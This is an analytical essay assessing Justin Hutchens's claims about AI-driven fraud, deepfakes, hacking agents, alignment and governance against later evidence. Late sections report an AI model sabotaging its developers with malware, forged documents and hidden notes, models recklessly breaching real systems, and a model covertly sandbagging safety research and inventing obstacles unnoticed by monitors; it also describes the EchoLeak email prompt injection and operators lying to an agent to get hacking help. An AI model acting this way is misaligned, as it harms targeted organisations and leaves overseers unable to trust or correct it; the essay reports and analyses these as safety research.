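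The scenario was realistic about how hospitals used the devices. In a pilot at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, patients in more than 100 rooms could ask Alexa to tell a nurse that they needed help getting to the bathroom. The system sent the request to an appropriate staff member's phone. A patient used to this would have little reason to find an identity check strange, since hospital staff routinely ask for names and dates of birth.

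Hutchens has not said that he tried the attack on real patients or that criminals have used it. The attack also lacks the main advantage of his other systems, because someone has to visit each device. One compromised speaker might collect details from every patient who later occupied the room, but an attacker who wanted thousands of Social Security numbers would probably do better to steal a database.

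*About Sociosploit*, on Hutchens's website, lists disembodiment attacks among "speculative future risks", even though he had already demonstrated one. He has household robots in mind. Security professionals use the term "evil maid attack" for tampering with a computer left unattended in a hotel room. Hutchens told BarCode that the evil maid could be the robot in your house.

### The Pentagon picture and the Gabon video

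Hutchens extends the argument from individual victims to whole populations. The automated personas used for fraud can also be used in influence operations, where they try to change people's beliefs rather than obtain their passwords. Image and video generators can produce fake evidence to support their claims. He also expects harm when people who know such fakes exist stop believing things that are true. He illustrates the two dangers with events in the United States and Gabon.

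On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a picture, apparently made with AI, of smoke rising beside a building they said was the Pentagon. One account posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification badge, and its false identity probably helped the picture spread. The local fire department soon announced that there had been no explosion. Hutchens says the picture caused "a significant dive in the stock markets", but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by only about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes. Anyone who knew about the picture in advance might still have profited from this small dip.

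The video in the Gabon case was probably genuine. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view, and his government said little about his condition. At New Year it released a recorded address in which he looked stiff and spoke with difficulty. Some of his opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising, which the government put down within hours.

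Hutchens says the revolt happened because people knew that deepfakes were possible, but the soldiers gave a different reason in their broadcast. They said the address had strengthened doubts about whether Bongo could do his job, which implies they believed the man on screen was Bongo. Later forensic examinations found no sign of manipulation. The deepfake rumour may well have added to the distrust, but a sick president and months of official secrecy would have caused plenty of distrust anyway.

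### Persuasion, polarisation and retreat

Hutchens predicts that people who can't tell what is real will rely on what they already believe. He expects them to become more polarised and to withdraw into closed groups, much as he has stopped answering calls from unknown numbers. He told BarCode that social media already polarises people by showing them their own opinions until moderates become extremists.

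Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested that last claim directly in *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023). For three months around the 2020 US election, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users, and found no measurable effect on polarisation. Three months can't undo years of habit, but if these feeds were as powerful as Hutchens suggests, some change should have appeared.

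Conversations with a language model do change people's minds, by modest amounts. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had models argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points. These people moved towards the other side rather than retreating into their existing beliefs. But they had agreed to take part in the conversation, whereas an influence operation first has to get people's attention.

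Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade worked much better, making it as much as 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. That loss of accuracy is a better reason for Hutchens to worry about deception than personalised messages are, since propagandists have no reason to mind the errors.

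So far, AI has increased the output of real propaganda operations more than their influence. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. After it adopted AI tools, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This finding extends Hutchens's argument about labour to propaganda. In a June 2025 report, OpenAI described a network, probably run from China, that used the company's models to write social media posts and the replies to them, so that the posts seemed to have an audience. Most of the influence operations in the report had reached few real people before OpenAI shut down their accounts.

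None of these studies measures the withdrawal that Hutchens fears. Jones and Bergen's results suggest one way it could happen, since a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects a real person. People who become more suspicious of strangers online will avoid some frauds but will also turn away some people who are telling the truth.

### Certifying where content comes from

Many technology companies have tried to deal with fakes by labelling whatever their AI systems generate. Hutchens thinks this is backwards, because most labels are easy to remove and a forger will remove them, so a picture without a label could be real or fake. He would instead have all content carry a record of its origin. A phone would sign each photograph it took, and editing software would sign each change. If nearly all honest content were signed, people would have reason to suspect anything that wasn't.

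His model is the system that protects websites. A trusted organisation, called a certificate authority, issues a certificate confirming that a site controls its web address, and the visitor's browser checks it automatically. Hutchens sees two obstacles to doing the same for photographs. Nearly everyone would have to take part, and the secret signing key would be inside a device its owner can take apart. Certificate authorities, by contrast, keep their keys on guarded servers. Someone who extracted the key from a phone could sign any forgery as a genuine photograph.

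The main industry standard is closer to his proposal than his criticism suggests. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, designed its Content Credentials for ordinary photographs as well as AI-generated pictures. A credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. The signature relies on certificates, as secure websites do, and if anyone alters the file without updating the record, the two no longer match. But taking part is voluntary, and many websites discard the record when a user uploads a picture. Most genuine pictures therefore still lack a credential, so viewers can infer very little from its absence.

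Manufacturers have made the keys harder to steal. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photographs with keys protected by a security chip. The same year, however, a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be tricked into signing a picture it had not taken, without anyone extracting the key. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates.

A perfect signature identifies a source but doesn't show that the content is true. A fraudulent website can have a valid certificate for its own address, and a camera can produce a valid signature for a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. In Gabon, a signature from the president's office would have done little to reassure people who thought the office was lying. Certification also does little about the conversations that worry Hutchens most, because anyone can copy a model's words into a message and send them from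 an ordinary account.

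## Autonomous agents, loss of control and governance

In the book's eighth chapter, *Weaponizing Technical Intelligence*, Hutchens explains that language models have learned the data formats and programming languages that computers use, as well as human language. A model can therefore turn a goal stated in plain English into commands that operate a computer. Developers call a language model an agent when it is connected to tools that let it choose and carry out a series of actions. Hutchens considers this the second main threat from language models, after their ability to manipulate people.

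### The hacking demonstration and the forecast

Hutchens demonstrated the threat with a simple loop that needed no human guidance once he had given an OpenAI model the goal of breaking into a particular system. The model proposed an action, a short program carried it out and returned the result, and the model then proposed the next action.

Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that the system did what he would expect of a junior penetration tester. He told BarCode that it was about as good as a proficient "script kiddie", a novice who relies on other people's tools. He told CyberArk that the method was "extremely effective already". A system with a novice's skills could be that effective if the targets were poorly defended, but in these interviews he doesn't say how many targets he tried or how often the model gained access.

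In a BarCode interview released on 12 February 2024, Hutchens said that in two to three years (February 2026 to February 2027) there "might" be fully automated attackers on the scale of an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and patient group usually backed by a government. Two months later he told CyberArk that GPT-5 or GPT-6 could well become a "highly powerful" hacking machine if someone gave it the right interface.

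### AI-run intrusions in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025) describes a more ambitious operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Claude Code at about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The operators got the model to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for, much as Hutchens had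 used pretexts to get past people.

This falls somewhat short of his forecast of software that could replace a state-backed group, because such a group still chose the targets and made the main decisions. The model also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. But if a model does 80 to 90 percent of the labour, the same staff can take on five to ten times as many targets. Hutchens's argument about scale therefore applies to technical hacking well before the hacking is fully automatic.

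The models have improved a great deal since then, and Hutchens was right that their hacking would not stay at novice level for long. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

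### Workplace assistants and invented software

An attacker may be able to use the victim's own AI agent instead of bringing one. Many companies use Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from the documents they have permission to open. Hutchens told CyberArk that an intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account will probably start by asking Copilot about the company. A ransomware gang would ask about the backups, and someone planning a fraudulent transfer would ask how the company makes payments. Security professionals call attacks that rely on the victim's own tools "living off the land."

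Hutchens recommends having another language model review these conversations for signs of misuse. For example, if an accounts clerk suddenly asks where the backups are, someone else might be using her account. The review is sensible, although the reviewing model would also read many innocent and possibly private questions.

He was too generous to Copilot when he said it introduced no new vulnerabilities and only made existing ones worse. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could let an outsider make Copilot leak internal data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

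The eighth chapter also covers accidents, which attackers can exploit too. One example is slop squatting, which gives CYBR.HAK.CAST's *Slop Squatting with Justin “Hutch” Hutchens* its title. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models and found that at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open models were invented. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but when an agent installs packages by itself, nobody has a chance to notice the mistake first.

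### Emergent abilities and superintelligence

Hutchens expects the hacking ability of AI models to grow in jumps. He told BarCode that a model can be useless at a task and then suddenly become very good at it when its developers make it larger, even if they change nothing else about its training. Researchers call such abilities emergent. When the host asked whether AI malware might one day defeat the controls meant to contain it, Hutchens said he didn't know and nobody else did either.

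Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparent jumps in model ability come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one intrusion in 1,000. At 80 percent per step it will complete about 11 in 100, and at 95 percent about 60 in 100. The improvement looks sudden if researchers count only completed intrusions, but steady if they score each step. The jump in completed intrusions still matters to victims, but defenders have a better chance of anticipating it than Hutchens suggests.

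He also thought that small, freely available models were one or two years behind the leading ones, and that an attack only the top laboratories' models could carry out might be possible on a home computer three years later. By late 2026 the gap had narrowed to some months for the best downloadable models, although most of them are far too large for a home computer.

Hutchens gave his fullest account of where AI was heading in July 2023, in the podcast episode *Superalignment*. He said it was not unreasonable to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most gifted people, within the decade. He cited GPT-4's exam results and a test that put it in the 99th percentile of human intelligence, and concluded that it was already at genius level. But that test covered only the text-based parts of an IQ test. A high score on a test designed for people was also a poor guide to what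 GPT-4 could do, since seven months later Hutchens rated its hacking at novice level.

Hutchens also claimed that each GPT model had improved on the last only because it was bigger. Size mattered enormously, but he himself credits feedback from human raters with making the models much better at conversation. Since late 2024, developers have made further large gains by training models to reason through problems before answering. In the tenth chapter, *The Future*, he adds that AI was beginning to speed up its own development by helping programmers write code, though it was not yet building better AI on its own.

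The episode is mainly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people want. Developers were relying on human raters for this, and Hutchens points out that the raters can't help once they no longer understand the answers well enough to judge them. OpenAI had just proposed building an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human, and running it at enormous scale. He thinks this fails either way:

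- If OpenAI runs many copies of a human-level system, none of them will understand a superintelligence any better than a person would.
- If it makes the system more intelligent, it has built a second superintelligence, which needs a third to align it, and so on without end.

He compares this to the old story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, "all the way down".

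The objection is strong against a single leap from human-level AI to superintelligence. But OpenAI planned to proceed "iteratively", a word Hutchens quotes but does not discuss. If people can align a system slightly more capable than themselves, and that system can help align a slightly more capable one, the chain starts with people and does not go back forever. Errors can still build up along the chain. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, ten steps have only about a 60 percent chance of all succeeding.

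A supervisor does not always have to be as capable as the system it supervises. Checking a mathematical proof, for example, is often easier than finding one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but still left much of GPT-4's ability unused.

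### Malicious people and misaligned models

In the ITSPmagazine interview about the book, Hutchens blamed malicious people for misusing machines and said that "it's not the machines that are the problem". This is hard to reconcile with his podcast episode a few months earlier, in which he called the risks of superintelligence "very real". The publisher's description of the book, which lists the alignment problem among "speculative future risks", suggests how he reconciles the two views. He seems to regard criminals as the current problem and the machines as a possible future one.

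By 2025 there was evidence that the later problem had begun to appear. The Cyber Cognition Podcast devoted part of an episode to Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its Claude 4 models. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a passage from the card about testers who found an early version of Claude Opus 4 trying to write self-spreading malware, forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. The testers thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

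Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

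People contributed to these incidents by setting the hacking tasks and misconfiguring the tests. But nobody involved was malicious, and a more careful model would have stopped. Hutchens came closer to describing this kind of failure when he told CyberArk that some of the risk comes from AI systems being complex and unreliable, not only from attackers.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes behaviour closer to deception. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent in matched tasks framed as research into making AI more capable. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying that it objected to the task. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. A security team that relied on such a model to test its defences could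 get bad work without knowing it.

Hutchens's claim still holds for the fraud he studies, where a person chooses the victim and collects the money, but not for agents in general, because an agent can do harm that no person intended.

### Flash wars

Several countries are developing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person's approval. Hutchens told BarCode that once rival armies have them, one side's weapons could respond to the other's faster than anyone could follow. The result might be a "flash war" that no human had decided to start.

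The idea comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes a large automated sale that set off a chain of rapid trades. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, mostly among themselves, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The exchange's computers then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

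No exchange can halt both sides of a war, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards as exchanges cancelled some of that day's trades. These differences make Hutchens's fear seem more reasonable. But drones and ships take time to move, and a border clash becomes a global war only if governments keep committing more forces. The comparison fits cyberattacks and automated missile defences best, because they already operate at machine speed.

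Much of the risk depends on which decisions governments hand over to AI. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out the most dangerous kind of automation, but it has no enforcement mechanism and does not cover other weapons.

### The race between the United States and China

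Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that countries need to work together on these problems. A few months later he told BarCode that he had "very little faith" they would. He describes the United States and China as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose each country gets 3 points if both hold back on AI, and 1 point if both race. A country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

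But Hutchens also thinks that superintelligence could be a disaster for everyone, which changes the calculation. Suppose the danger takes 2 points from both countries whenever either of them races. Racing alone now earns only 2, so a country that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. If it expected its rival to race, it would still race, because it would lose 1 point by racing and 2 by holding back. The difficulty is now a lack of trust, which inspections or other ways of checking compliance could reduce. If Hutchens is right about the danger, he has more reason to hope for an agreement than he allows.

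Hutchens predicted that China would probably invade Taiwan in "the next couple years", though he said he hoped to be wrong. China's leaders already wanted to control the island, and an invasion would also cut off America's supply of advanced chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90 percent of those used to train AI. He thought a long war might halt the AI race for years, while a quick Chinese victory could end America's lead.

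China had not invaded by early December 2026. The chip argument is also weaker than it looks, because China probably couldn't use the factories after an invasion either. They rely on foreign equipment, materials and engineers, and the fighting could easily destroy them. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which slightly reduces what China would gain by cutting off the supply.

### Laboratories and risk management

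Hutchens expected little from national regulation because he thought a government that feared losing the AI race wouldn't restrict its own companies. Governments have since done somewhat more than he expected. The European Union's AI Act began taking effect in stages in 2024, and California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But neither law limits how capable a model may be, so he was right about the restriction that matters most to him.

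He placed most of his hope in the laboratories. The people closest to the technology, he told BarCode, seemed to understand the risks and might "do the right thing by us". He pointed to OpenAI's large safety division, but said the company was so secretive that he couldn't tell how much of its safety work was genuine. Soon afterwards, in May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team responsible for the superalignment plan after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

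The record since then is better in some ways. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's six-month assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. The assessment drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These are signs of restraint, but laboratories can lower the standards they set for themselves.

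Hutchens recommends that ordinary companies adopt model risk management, which banks have practised under SR 11-7, guidance the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011. Under this guidance, banks should have people who did not build a model challenge its assumptions, and should compare the model's predictions with actual results. He also recommends the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, Google's guidance on securing AI systems, and a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE.

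Hutchens thinks companies should hire people specifically for AI governance, because otherwise it tends to fall to an IT employee who already has three or four other jobs. He says companies should ask how each system could go wrong and then test how likely that is. As a rule of thumb, he considers a model usually safe for summarising a document it has been given, but much riskier as a source of facts.

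The banking approach works best when a company can check a model's predictions. A bank, for example, can compare last year's default estimates with the actual defaults. An agent might take hundreds of different actions in a day, many with no single right answer, so it also needs limits on what it can do without approval. Hutchens acknowledges that a company's own risk programme protects its customers and investors but does little about the wider dangers to society.

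### Defensive uses and Samad's criticism

Samad's main complaint about the book is that Hutchens considers only what malicious people might do with language models. He wanted a more balanced account that included their benefits in healthcare, education, customer service and industry. A book about misuse doesn't need to cover those benefits, but it does need to consider defence, because the danger from AI attacks depends partly on how much AI helps the people trying to stop them.

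Hutchens has said in interviews that security companies collect far more conversations from criminal forums than their analysts can read, and that a language model can pick out the ones that matter to a particular client. It can also condense many security alerts into a short account of what happened. He told BarCode about a company whose software turned plain descriptions of past incidents into automated responses, which previously took considerable technical skill to write.

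He still believes that "attackers are always going to have the edge", because a defender has to protect every way in and an attacker needs only one. The arithmetic supports him for the initial break-in. If a company has 100 possible entry points, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is about 63 percent. But the intruder then has to move through the network without setting off any alarms, and a single mistake can expose them.

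Defenders can also look for flaws before attackers do, and AI has made this much cheaper. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. For similar reasons, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

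But a patch protects only the systems that have it, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into the rest. Large technology companies can update quickly, but a hospital with old equipment may take months. This is a good reason to follow Hutchens's advice to get the basics right. He told CyberArk that major breaches often happen because an organisation overlooked something simple.
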